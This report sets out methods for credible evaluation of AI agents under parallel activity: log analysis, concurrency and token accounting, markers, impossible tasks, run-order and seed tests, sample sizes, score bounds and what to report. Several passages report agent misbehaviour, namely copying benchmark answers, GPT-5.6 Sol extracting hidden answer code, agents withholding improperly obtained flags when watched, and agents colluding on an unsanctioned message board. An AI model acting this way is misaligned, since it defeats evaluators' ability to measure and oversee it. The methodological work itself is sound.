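Kernel records can show that an agent copied a file, but usually not why. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should also study the agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and grading. They group the problems this analysis has found by the inference each one undermines.

| Inference | Problem | Example from the logs |
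|---|---|---|
| From score to capability | The score is too high | Web agents found a benchmark's dataset online and copied the answers |
| From score to capability | The score is too low | Installing missing Python packages raised a cybersecurity score by 10% |
| From capability to usefulness | A pass hides poor quality | Maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench repairs that pass |
| From capability to safe use | The score hides harmful actions | Agents charged or refunded customers more than double the correct amount |

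The taxonomy has no category for parallel activity, but a helper or a neighbouring run could cause any of these problems.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide which inference to test, check that the log contains everything needed to test it, have people validate the labels, and compare how often the labelled behaviour occurs in passing and failing runs. If the comparison shows that agents copied from other runs only in runs that failed, the copying didn't inflate the score.

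The researchers tried the method on the airline tasks of τ-bench, using runs by 13 models. First they looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that more capable agents failed relatively often. Two language models then judged whether the failures were the agents' fault, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found flaws in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

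Excluding the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 (success in all five attempts) from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the excluded tasks, so the score rose because agents almost always got zero on them. The higher figure is a better estimate for the sound tasks, but it doesn't measure how the agents would do on corrected versions of the faulty ones.

The logs also showed differences between models with similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy.

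Kirgis and colleagues want model and benchmark releases to include logs, with redaction or restricted access where necessary. They also recommend common log formats, better analysis tools and a public register of each benchmark's known problems. Companies that deploy agents should help decide which actions count as failures.

The second step, checking that the log is complete, matters most for parallel activity. The harness has to save the subagents' messages as well as the main conversation. Even then, the log won't show which other customers' requests the provider was processing.

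### Estimating the number of workers

When nobody has logged the workers individually, time can reveal how many there were. Let $N(t)$ be the number of workers active at time $t$, $b_i$ the time that worker $i$ was busy, and $T$ the elapsed time. Each worker adds one to $N(t)$ while it is busy, so

$$\text{mean concurrency} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T N(t)\,dt = \frac{\sum_i b_i}{T}$$

If a system used 90 worker-minutes in 30 minutes, three workers were active on average. An evaluator who knew only of a main agent and one subagent could account for at most 60 of those minutes, so at least one other worker must have been active.

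Different patterns of activity can produce the same average. Three workers may have been busy throughout, or six may have worked for 15 minutes and then stopped. Workers may have overlapped even if the average is below one, because two may have been active together before a long pause.

Token counts give a rougher estimate of how many instances were running. If one instance of a model writes 50 tokens per second, it can write 90,000 in 30 minutes, so a bill for 270,000 tokens over that time suggests three instances. But one instance on a server three times as fast would produce the same bill.

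The formula holds for the true busy times, but the evaluator may not have them. Suppose the provider reports 30 minutes of work by the main model but leaves out 60 minutes of work by hidden helpers. The evaluator then calculates a concurrency of one. If the provider instead reports work that never happened, the estimate is too high.

Estimating the hidden work from outside doesn't solve this problem. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes predicting the length of a model's hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and two others and found that a dishonest provider could get inflated counts past all three. Even when users could see the full reasoning, a provider could overstate its token count by about 51%, because the same text can be split into tokens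 in several ways. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes a similar risk for the number of hidden calls an agent service reports.

Hoque and colleagues show what a provider could do, but present no evidence that any provider does it. Their conclusion matters for honest providers too, because an evaluator who gets all the evidence from the provider can't tell whether a report is complete. They suggest verifying the computation with secure hardware or cryptographic proofs, or having a third party repeat it.

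### Markers and impossible tasks

To test for a connection between two runs, an evaluator can place a random string in one and search for it in the other. Wu and colleagues used this method to show that information could pass between two containers. A long random string is very unlikely to appear by chance, so finding it in the second run is strong evidence of a path between them.

Agents may change the string when they copy it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark of discrimination by agents, therefore searches first for an exact match, ignoring capitalization and spacing, and then for near matches with altered or missing characters. Neither search would find a useful idea that an agent had passed on in its own words.

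Failing to find a marker is also only limited evidence that nothing transfers between runs. If the marker doesn't cross in 100 pairs of runs, the true rate of transfer could still be as high as about 3%, because $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Markers that the evaluator places in the task files provide little evidence about the transfer of material that agents create later.

The evaluator needs the provider's help to detect traffic on the provider's side. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes tracing an agent to its owner by putting markers in the agent's input and having the provider search its session logs for them.

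To detect cheating without having to guess the route, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends adding a case whose reference answer no honest analysis could produce. An agent that gives this answer must have obtained it improperly, whether from a neighbouring run, from the grader or by a route nobody had thought of. The method misses agents that have found the answers but don't use them. It may also encourage the behaviour it is meant to detect, as impossible tasks did in July 2026.

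### Reversing the order

If run A leaves something behind that helps run B, B should do better after A than before it. An evaluator can therefore run some pairs as A then B and others as B then A. If B's pass rate depends on the order, something probably carries over.

Small effects take many runs to detect. If B passes 50% of the time when it goes first and 60% when it follows A, the evaluator needs roughly 390 runs in each order for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The evaluator should choose the order at random, as in Melis's timing comparisons.

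Reversing the order of runs works poorly when they overlap, since each can affect the other throughout. It also misses a background process that affects B equally in both orders.

### Repeating a run from the same state

In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied how conditions unrelated to an agent can change its results. They mainly used Agent Security Bench (ASB), which offers agents an attacker's tool and records whether the attack succeeds. They call a condition content-free if the claim doesn't mention it and it carries no information about the agent, the attack or the defence being tested.

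One such condition is the hash seed, a number that affects how the programming language Python orders some collections. ASB puts the agent's tools in such a collection, so the seed can decide whether the attacker's tool comes first or last in the list. To measure the effect of changing a condition from $n$ to $n'$, Bounite and Iklassov count the cases whose result changes:

$$I(n,n') = \frac{\text{cases with different results}}{\text{cases measured in both runs}}$$

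Evaluators also repeat the run without changing anything. The share of results that differ in this repeat is the floor, and a changed condition has a visible influence only if $I$ exceeds it.

On servers that Bounite and Iklassov set up to be deterministic, the floor was zero for all seven models. Changing the seed altered an average of 2.3% to 14.2% of results, depending on the model, and up to 17% for one pair of seeds. The overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 percentage points, because many changes cancelled out. With Gemma-3-27B, 7% of the results changed between two seeds, but an evaluator who compared only the overall rates would have missed this because both were 8.2%.

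The researchers then traced the changes to the order of the tools. In 5,439 comparisons, two different seeds happened to produce the same order, and the result never changed. All 1,313 changes occurred in the other 15,331 comparisons, where the order differed. Sorting the tools alphabetically made the order stable, but it also moved the attacker's tools to the front, because their names begin with capital letters. One model's attack success rate was 18.8 points higher with this order than with its reverse.

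To decide whether a defence had an effect, they compare the measured difference $\Delta$ with the influence of the condition on each side:

$$|\Delta| > I_{\text{defended}} + I_{\text{undefended}}$$

The difference has to pass this test at both seeds. For one defence, which repeats the task after every tool result, changing the seed altered 44 of 400 results with the defence and 59 without it. Together these changes amount to 25.8 points, far more than the measured reductions of 4.5 and 1.8 points, so the defence failed the test. However, it reduced successful attacks by 4.8 points (adjusted p = 0.016) when the researchers shuffled the tools with recorded random keys and averaged over eight keys. The strict test protects against false claims but can miss small real effects.

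An evaluator could study parallel activity in the same way by varying the number of neighbouring runs. They would run the bug-fixing tasks once alone and once with 39 neighbours, then compare the changes in results with those from repeating a run under the same conditions.

Repeating a test unchanged can also reveal conditions nobody recorded. If the software and the server are deterministic, identical inputs must produce identical results, so a different result means that some unrecorded input changed. Bounite and Iklassov found such a case when two copies of a model server with the same settings differed on 116 of 397 results. One copy had compiled its computations afresh, and the other had loaded them from a cache. The researchers suspect that the two copies rounded numbers differently, but they didn't confirm it.

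Identical results from a repeated test are weaker evidence about unplanned activity than differing results are. Results will be identical if a background process does the same thing both times, or if the evaluator has fixed the random seed.

The method is less useful on commercial services because their results vary even when the test stays the same. Simply repeating the tests changed 13.8% of the ASB results with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% with Gemini 4 Argon, so the researchers couldn't separate the seed's influence from the variation in the service. An evaluator also can't tell whether this variation comes from random sampling, routing or a hidden process.

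The deterministic servers handled only one request at a time. When a server processed requests in batches, 1.4% to 6.3% of the results for four agents changed between repeats with the same seed. The method therefore works best after the evaluator has removed batching, one of the main kinds of parallel activity.

Counting changed results can hide a real effect when a service's results vary between runs. Suppose an agent passes a task 50% of the time alone and 60% of the time with neighbours. A run alone has a 50% chance of giving a different result from a second run, whether or not the second run has neighbours. The evaluator has to compare pass rates over many repeats to find the effect.

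### Missed activity and false alarms

A search for rare activity can produce mostly false alarms even if the detector is fairly good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs received help from another run, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the others. It will flag about 9 real cases and 50 false ones.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of building AI agents, deliberately uses a sensitive text search for leaked answers. The search flagged 348 passages across seven tasks, but human readers found no leaks in them. Some agents, for example, had used the phrase "ground truth" about test cases they had invented. A random marker avoids such accidental matches, but it can find only material that contains the marker.

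Language models that read logs miss some faults and raise false alarms. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5 identified 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but flagged 12 that the researchers considered sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified 24 and flagged nine that they considered sound. Some of these alarms may have been correct, since in a separate manual review, Amazon researchers agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50 tasks. The reviewers saw the models' suggestions before making their own checks, which may have made the models look more accurate.

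The order of the evidence can also affect a model's answers. Bounite and Iklassov asked seven models whether to allow 98 proposed tool calls, and six of the models changed their decisions on 17% to 91% of the calls when the same evidence appeared in a different order. Deciding whether to allow a tool call is different from looking for hidden activity in a log, but evaluators who use a model to search logs should check whether its answers change when the evidence is reordered.

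How much missed cases and false alarms matter depends on the question. Kirgis and colleagues advise minimizing missed cases when a single deleted database would be serious, because people can check a few alarms by hand. An evaluator who wants to estimate how often runs influenced each other has to account for both kinds of error.

### Does monitoring change the result?

Monitoring uses some of the computer's resources, so it could become a confound. AgentSight slowed three programming jobs by 0.4%, 3.4% and 4.9%, an average of 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each job only three times with the tool and three times without it. The largest slowdown was 1.1 seconds on a job of about 23 seconds, and variation in the model's response time could easily have caused it.

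Cui and colleagues measured how much Agent-Warden slowed a repetitive workload that ran without a model for 90 rounds. It added 0.2% to 1.1% to the running time on a fast desktop processor and 3.5% on a slower one. A real agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so Agent-Warden would probably slow it by a smaller percentage.

A 3.5% slowdown would add less than two minutes to a fifty-minute repair. Only runs that need more than about 58 minutes would miss a one-hour limit because of it. But neither study measured pass rates or the effect of monitoring forty agents on one busy machine. An evaluator can check whether monitoring changes scores by monitoring a random half of the runs and comparing the two halves.

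Agents may also behave differently if they know or suspect that someone is watching, as when the agents in July 2026 held back flags they had obtained improperly. Monitoring that runs outside an agent's container is harder for it to notice than a logging program among its files.

### What each method can find

| Method | Activity it can detect | Access it needs | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
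| Process and file records | Background jobs and files that other programs read | The machine on which the agent works | Provider's servers and outside websites |
| Network records | Contact with other machines | The agent's network connection | What happens to information after it arrives |
| Tool records and transcripts | Delegation, copied answers and tool errors | Complete logs, including those of subagents | Missing or falsified entries |
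| Time accounts | More work than the known workers could have done | Busy time of every worker | Hidden workers and the pattern of overlap |
| Token and cost accounts | Unexpected use of models | Counts that the evaluator can verify | Misreported work; parallel and sequential work can look alike |
| Unique markers | A path between two runs | Both runs' files and logs | Paraphrased information and untested paths |
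| Impossible tasks | Use of leaked answers, whatever the route | The task set and the grader | Leaks that agents don't use |
| Reversed run order | Effects of an earlier run on a later one | The schedule, and enough runs | Effects that are the same in both orders |
| Repeats from the same declared state | Unrecorded conditions that change between runs | Recorded settings and a deterministic server | Unrecorded conditions that stay the same |

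## What can evaluators do when they cannot isolate a process?

Suppose an evaluator finds in the logs of the bug-fixing test that all forty runs used one package server and that several agents started more subagents than planned. The evaluator can't simply switch off the server and the subagents, because the repairs need downloaded packages and customers use the agent with its subagents. The test may still be useful. There are seven ways to deal with a process that keeps running, and each relies on an assumption that isolation would have made unnecessary.

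| Response | In the bug-fixing test | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Block the process and verify the block | Give each run its own package server and check that nothing crosses between them | The check covers every route that matters |
| Hold the process constant | Always run forty agents at once | The process affects all the compared agents equally |
| Vary it deliberately | Run the tasks with and without subagents | Nothing else changes when the evaluator switches the process on or off |
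| Randomise its timing | Start the runs of two agents in random order | Neither agent changes the conditions that the other meets |
| Group connected runs | Treat all the runs on one server as a group | Runs in different groups don't affect each other |
| Bound its effect | Calculate the score as if every affected run had failed, then as if every one had passed | The evaluator has found all the affected runs |
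| Narrow the claim | Report how the agents did while sharing a server | The narrower claim still answers somebody's question |

It usually makes sense to try these responses in this order. Blocking removes the effect, so nobody has to estimate it. Narrowing the claim is nearly always possible, but it leaves part of the original question unanswered. A single test may need several of them. For example, the evaluator might close a route between containers, keep the load on the package server constant, and calculate bounds for three runs with missing logs. If no response supports a conclusion, Casheekar and Tangirala advise reporting the question as unresolved.

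### Blocking a process or holding it constant

An evaluator who blocks a route between runs needs evidence that the block works, and must also test the method used to check it. If a marker from one run never turns up in another, the block may be working or the search for the marker may be broken. To test the search, the evaluator can open the route on purpose and check whether the search finds the marker. This is called a positive control. *EnvOS* (2026), which presents a system for auditing agents that use computers, describes a similar test that corrupts stored evidence on purpose to check whether the system's evaluator detects the change.

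Another check is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model as if they came from different ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one in its method for detecting changes in a model's behaviour. In the bug-fixing test, the evaluator could compare two batches of runs from the same agent under supposedly identical conditions. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, some process is still affecting one batch more than the other.

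The same method includes equivalence tests, which can show that a process has a negligible effect on scores. If scores with and without neighbouring runs don't differ significantly, that isn't enough, because the test may have been too small to detect an effect. In an equivalence test, the evaluator decides beforehand what difference would be negligible, say 3 points, and then checks that the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3.

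If blocking isn't possible, the evaluator can at least give every agent the same conditions. Running the same number of copies of each agent may not be enough, because forty copies of an agent that downloads twice as much as another put twice the load on the package server. Even when the load is the same for every agent, the results apply only to that load.

### Subagents and shared memory

Deliberate variation turns a nuisance into something the evaluator can measure. Suppose the coding agent has two optional features. It can start subagents, and it can use a shared memory, a set of notes that all its workers can read and write. The evaluator runs the same tasks in all four combinations, which makes this a two-by-two factorial experiment. These are invented scores:

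| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| No subagents | 40 | 45 |
| Subagents | 48 | 60 |

Subagents alone add 8 points and shared memory alone adds 5. If the two effects simply added up, the agent with both features would score 53. It scores 60, and the extra 7 points are the interaction:

$$60 - 48 - 45 + 40 = 7$$

These points can't be credited to either feature alone. For example, one subagent might write down a finding that saves another an hour of searching, which is possible only if the agent has both subagents and shared notes.

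The interaction makes it easy to misstate how much a feature contributes. Removing one feature at a time from the full agent gives 15 points for subagents (60 − 45) and 12 for memory (60 − 48). These add up to 27 points, 7 more than the full agent's actual gain over the plain one, because they count the interaction twice. Adding one feature at a time to the plain agent gives 8 points for subagents and 5 for memory, which leaves the interaction out. Splitting the 7-point interaction equally gives subagents 11.5 points and memory 8.5, but the equal split is a convention rather than an experimental result.

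Testing only the plain agent and the full agent shows the total gain of 20 points but not what makes it up. Kim and colleagues' comparisons of whole teams with a single agent have the same limit.

The experiment also requires that turning a feature on or off changes nothing else. If turning on subagents also raises the token allowance, the evaluator has to hold the allowance constant or vary it as a third factor, which doubles the number of combinations from four to eight.

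### Planning under two budgets

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, ran an experiment of this kind with 40 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They varied whether the agent started work directly or went through a separate planning stage first, and they varied the token budget, which planning and execution had to share. The planner could look through the program's files but couldn't see the description of the bug. Each combination had 240 runs (40 tasks × two models × three repetitions).

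| | 12,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Planning first | 36.2% | 51.2% |
| Effect of planning | −23.3 points | −8.3 points |

Doubling the budget did not change the direct agent's score but raised the planning agent's by 15 points, an interaction of 15 points (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 25.8). The planning agent probably improved because it stopped running out of tokens. With the smaller budget, planning used roughly half the tokens, and 46% of the runs that began with planning hit the limit. With the larger budget, fewer than 1% did. The direct agent had tokens to spare under both budgets.

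An evaluator who tested only one budget would have found either a large harm from planning or a modest one, and either finding would have been correct for that budget. The experiment is a fairly extreme case, since few developers would hide the bug from the planner. Its tasks are also narrow, with 35 of the 40 coming from one project, the web framework Django. Planning and execution ran one after the other, so the result concerns competition for a shared budget, not simultaneous work. But the effect of using subagents that share a budget could also depend on the budget's size.

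### Randomising the timing

Evaluators can't control how busy a provider's servers are, but they can start the runs in random order, as in Melis's timing comparisons, so that neither agent systematically gets the busy periods. Zhang, Xu and Chen randomised the order of runs within each part of their experiment.

The load still adds random variation to the scores, and randomising doesn't help when one agent creates the load that slows the other.

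### Sixty thousand attempts at software repair

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much scores vary when nothing has deliberately changed. It tested twelve combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token). Each combination attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, producing 60,000 records in total.

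The best and worst attempts by the same combination at the full set differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic. At that setting, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% in the R2E-Gym harness.

Small differences early in a run can grow. In one case, Qwen3-32B tried twice to fix the same Django class at temperature zero and wrote the same first 93 tokens both times. Then one attempt searched for the class in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched a whole directory and succeeded. Typically, two attempts at a task diverged within the first 1% of the record.

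If an evaluator adds 39 neighbouring runs and the score drops by 3 points, the drop may be ordinary variation and not an effect of the added runs. Some of that ordinary variation may itself come from parallel activity. Bjarnason and colleagues name parallel computation and the batching of requests among the reasons a model isn't deterministic at temperature zero, but they didn't measure these separately, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

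### How many runs does a 3-point difference take?

Bjarnason and colleagues also give a formula for the number of observations needed in each condition to detect a difference $\Delta$:

$$n \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one observation. For the usual 5% significance level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. A run that passes about half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a 3-point difference takes

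$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.80 \times 0.5}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}360$$

independent runs in each condition, or about 8,720 in total. Connected runs count for less, as the effective sample size showed, so a test on shared servers may need many more. Halving the difference to 1.5 points would quadruple the number.

Interactions are even harder to detect because their estimates combine the random variation of four scores. With independent runs and scores near 50%, detecting the 7-point interaction between subagents and shared memory would take about 1,600 runs in each of the four combinations. Detecting a 7-point difference between two agents would take about 800 runs of each agent.

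These numbers assume that every run has a new task. Reusing a fixed set of tasks requires fewer runs, because many tasks are so easy or so hard for an agent that they nearly always give the same result. In the SWE-bench experiment, the median standard deviation for a full set of 500 tasks was 1.5 points. By the same formula, detecting a 3-point difference would then take four attempts at the full set, or 2,000 runs per agent. But the result describes only those 500 tasks. To claim that one agent is better at repairing software in general, an evaluator also has to allow for the possibility that another 500 tasks might have favoured the other agent.

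### Pairing by task

Both agents should normally attempt the same tasks. If they attempt different ones, an agent may come out ahead because its tasks happened to be easier. When they share the tasks, a very hard one tends to defeat both and has little effect on the difference between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends analysing such results in pairs. If $A$ and $B$ are the two agents' results on a task, the variance of the difference is

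$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)$$

Suppose that both agents pass about half the tasks and that their results on the same task have correlation $r$. The number of runs per agent then falls from 4,360 to

$$4{,}360 \times (1 - r)$$

Wang compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the difference between two models' results has about the same variance as one model's results. This corresponds to a correlation of $r = 0.5$ and would reduce the required runs to about 2,180 per agent, one for each task.

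Repeating each task several times and averaging the results can help further. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. When two models score near 50% and answer each problem once, their scores must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. The true difference must be somewhat larger than these thresholds to be detected reliably. Averaging can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 164 problems.

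If the evaluator runs both members of a pair under the same load, pairing can cancel some of the load's effect along with the effect of task difficulty. Running them side by side on one machine is riskier, because one agent could fill the memory and make the other fail, which would be counted in the paired analysis as a real advantage for the first agent.

### Grouping connected runs

If runs remain connected, the evaluator can keep each result and describe the connections with a statistical model or, more simply, treat each connected group as one unit. A common way to do the latter is a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups at random, recalculates the score each time, and uses the spread of those scores to estimate the uncertainty. Zhang, Xu and Chen drew whole tasks, keeping all the runs of each task together. For the bug-fixing test, the evaluator would draw whole package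 servers with all their runs. This method requires several separate servers and does not remove any bias in the average score.

Grouping deals with only one source of understated uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding by Messing (2026) that typical language model evaluation pipelines produce standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

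### Bounding a score

Sometimes the evaluator knows which runs a process may have affected but not what it did to them. Suppose that 62 of 100 runs succeed, and the logs show unresolved parallel activity in 12 of the 100, including 9 of the successes. The other 88 runs are sound, and 53 of them succeed.

| Treatment of the 12 affected runs | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 53% |
| Leave them out | 60% (53 of 88) |
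| Accept the recorded results | 62% |
| Count them all as successes | 65% |

For these 100 runs, the score without the parallel activity lies somewhere between 53% and 65%. The upper end is above the recorded 62% because the activity may have caused the three failures among the affected runs. The range holds only if the other 88 runs were unaffected. If the activity also helped one of the 53 successes counted as sound, the lower end drops to 52%.

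If agents start more subagents on hard tasks, leaving the runs out can be misleading, as it was with the killed runs on the overloaded machine.

Knowing the direction of the effect would narrow the range. If the activity could only have helped, the three failures would have happened without it too, and the score lies between 53% and 62%. The evaluator needs evidence for that assumption, because such activity can also cause failures. In July 2026, some of the agents on the unsanctioned message board ruined their own runs to gather information for others.

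A range can settle a question if every value in it leads to the same conclusion, which is Casheekar and Tangirala's test. Here, every value in the range puts the agent above half of the 100 tasks, but only some put it at 60% or higher. If a second agent scored 58% with no affected runs, evaluators could not tell which of the two did better. Claims about new tasks must also allow for sampling error. If the runs are independent, adding the usual 95% margin at each end widens the range to about 43% to 74%, so evaluators could not safely claim that the agent would pass more than half of new tasks.

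In Zhang, Xu and Chen's study, one of 1,200 results in a second set of experiments was missing. The affected condition had 109 successes in 239 recorded runs. Its success rate is 45.4% if the missing run is counted as a failure and 45.8% if it is counted as a success, and the study's conclusions are the same either way.

*Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?* applies the idea to existing benchmarks. It sorts completed runs by whether their stored evidence supports the benchmark's claim of success, contradicts it, or is inconclusive, and then reports bounds on the score. To do this fairly, the evaluator has to recheck successes as well as failures. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) rechecked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that 23 of these verdicts were wrong and could not decide another five, so between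 15.3% and 18.7% of the verdicts in the sample were wrong. But they examined no successes, so their audit can't show whether the benchmarks' overall scores were too low or too high.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators treat a few runs can matter far more than it does in the 100-run example. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR summarises a model's ability with its 50% time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

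The disputed runs in this evaluation were cases of cheating, not of concurrency. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

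| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The first estimate puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. The last is more than 23 times as high, and METR says it is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. Sol could look ordinary for its time or far ahead of every other model, depending only on how METR counted the cheating.

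The estimates are so far apart partly because a time horizon depends heavily on the long tasks where a model starts to fail, rather than being an average over all runs. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of those tasks. Leaving out the affected runs gave a score near the middle of the range in the 100-run example, but here it produced an interval from less than two working days to more than five working years.

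METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. When a result depends on the disputed runs, an evaluator may have to rely on other evidence that has its own weaknesses.

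Evaluators also shouldn't copy METR's standard rule without thought. Failing a run makes sense when the model broke the rules of the task. But an agent slowed by neighbouring processes hasn't broken any rule, so counting its run as a failure would penalize the agent for the evaluator's setup.

### Choosing the rule before seeing the scores

An evaluator who decides how to treat affected runs after seeing the results can pick the treatment that gives the preferred score, perhaps without noticing. *EnvOS* therefore fixes the conditions for a valid run beforehand, checks them first, and judges success only in the runs that meet them, so a faulty test environment doesn't count as a failure by the agent. *ParEvalLayer* (2026), a study of when a partly completed evaluation can support a decision, recommends that live benchmarks also fix in advance the order of tasks, the stopping rule, and the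 policies for retries and grader failures.

*Accelerate Bench* shows how to account fully for runs. It lists 768 scored runs, three for each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks. It also lists 215 runs that ended in failed requests to the model's provider, 108 that the infrastructure cancelled, 18 that hit other infrastructure errors and 4 with errors of unknown cause. Continuations or new runs replaced these. Which runs count depends on when they finished and how they ended, never on their scores. Without this list, readers would not know that the benchmark had replaced hundreds of runs.

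### Narrowing the claim

If the range is too wide to be useful, the evaluator can make a narrower claim from the score. For example, the evaluator of the bug-fixing test could report that the coding product passed 62 of 100 tasks with up to five subagents per run and forty runs sharing a server. Zhang and colleagues accept this kind of relabelling.

Evaluators can make this claim without estimating what the subagents or the server contributed. But a buyer who plans to run one copy on an otherwise idle machine can't tell from it what to expect. And if the agents passed some tasks by copying answers from each other, the 62% wouldn't be a useful measure of software repair even with a more exact label. Narrowing the claim works best when someone will use the system under the stated conditions.

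### Does isolation make the test unrealistic?

A developer could object that separating processes makes the test unlike real use. Customers run coding agents with subagents and caches on busy servers, so a test without these conditions measures a different product from the one customers use. Removing a process can also disadvantage an agent designed to rely on it.

The objection is right about the limits of an isolated test. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, also separates benchmarks of a model alone from benchmarks of a model in its harness. An evaluator with the resources to do so should therefore test both a restricted condition and the deployed configuration, and label each score with its condition, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses.

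Zhang, Xu and Chen's second set of experiments shows that testing under only one condition can be misleading. This time they let a planner see the description of the bug. With 12,000 tokens, the agent that planned scored about 10 points below the one that worked directly. With 24,000 tokens, it scored 29.6 points above it. An evaluator who tested only with 12,000 tokens would have chosen the worse agent for use with 24,000.

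In the deployed condition, the evaluator should keep the processes that customers will encounter and block the ones that exist only because of the test. Customers' agents have subagents, for example, but they don't usually have a message board where other agents post answers to the same tasks. Evaluators also can't safely attribute the gap between the two conditions to any one process. If the deployed agent has subagents, shared memory and a larger budget, the gap includes the effects of all three and their interactions.

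### What to report

Readers can judge these choices only if they know about them. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues checked, eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. For a test with parallel activity, a short list covers most of what a reader needs:

- System boundary: whether the score describes the model alone or includes its harness and subagents, when the outcome counts, and what counts as one run.
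- Versions: the exact model, harness, tasks and grader, with the provider and the dates of the test. A family name is not enough. Dong and colleagues used a Claude Sonnet model as one of their judges but didn't keep its exact version, so nobody can repeat that part of the audit exactly.
- Worker limits: the largest number of subagents per run and of runs at the same time, together with the numbers that actually occurred.
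- Budgets: the limits on tokens, tool calls, money and time, and whether the workers share them.
- Resources: the guaranteed and maximum processor capacity and memory for each run, and how many runs failed because of the infrastructure.
- Shared services: every server, account, cache or website through which one run could affect another, and how the evaluator checked it.
- Unresolved runs: how many there were and why, the rule for treating them and when the evaluator chose it, and the lowest and highest scores they allow.
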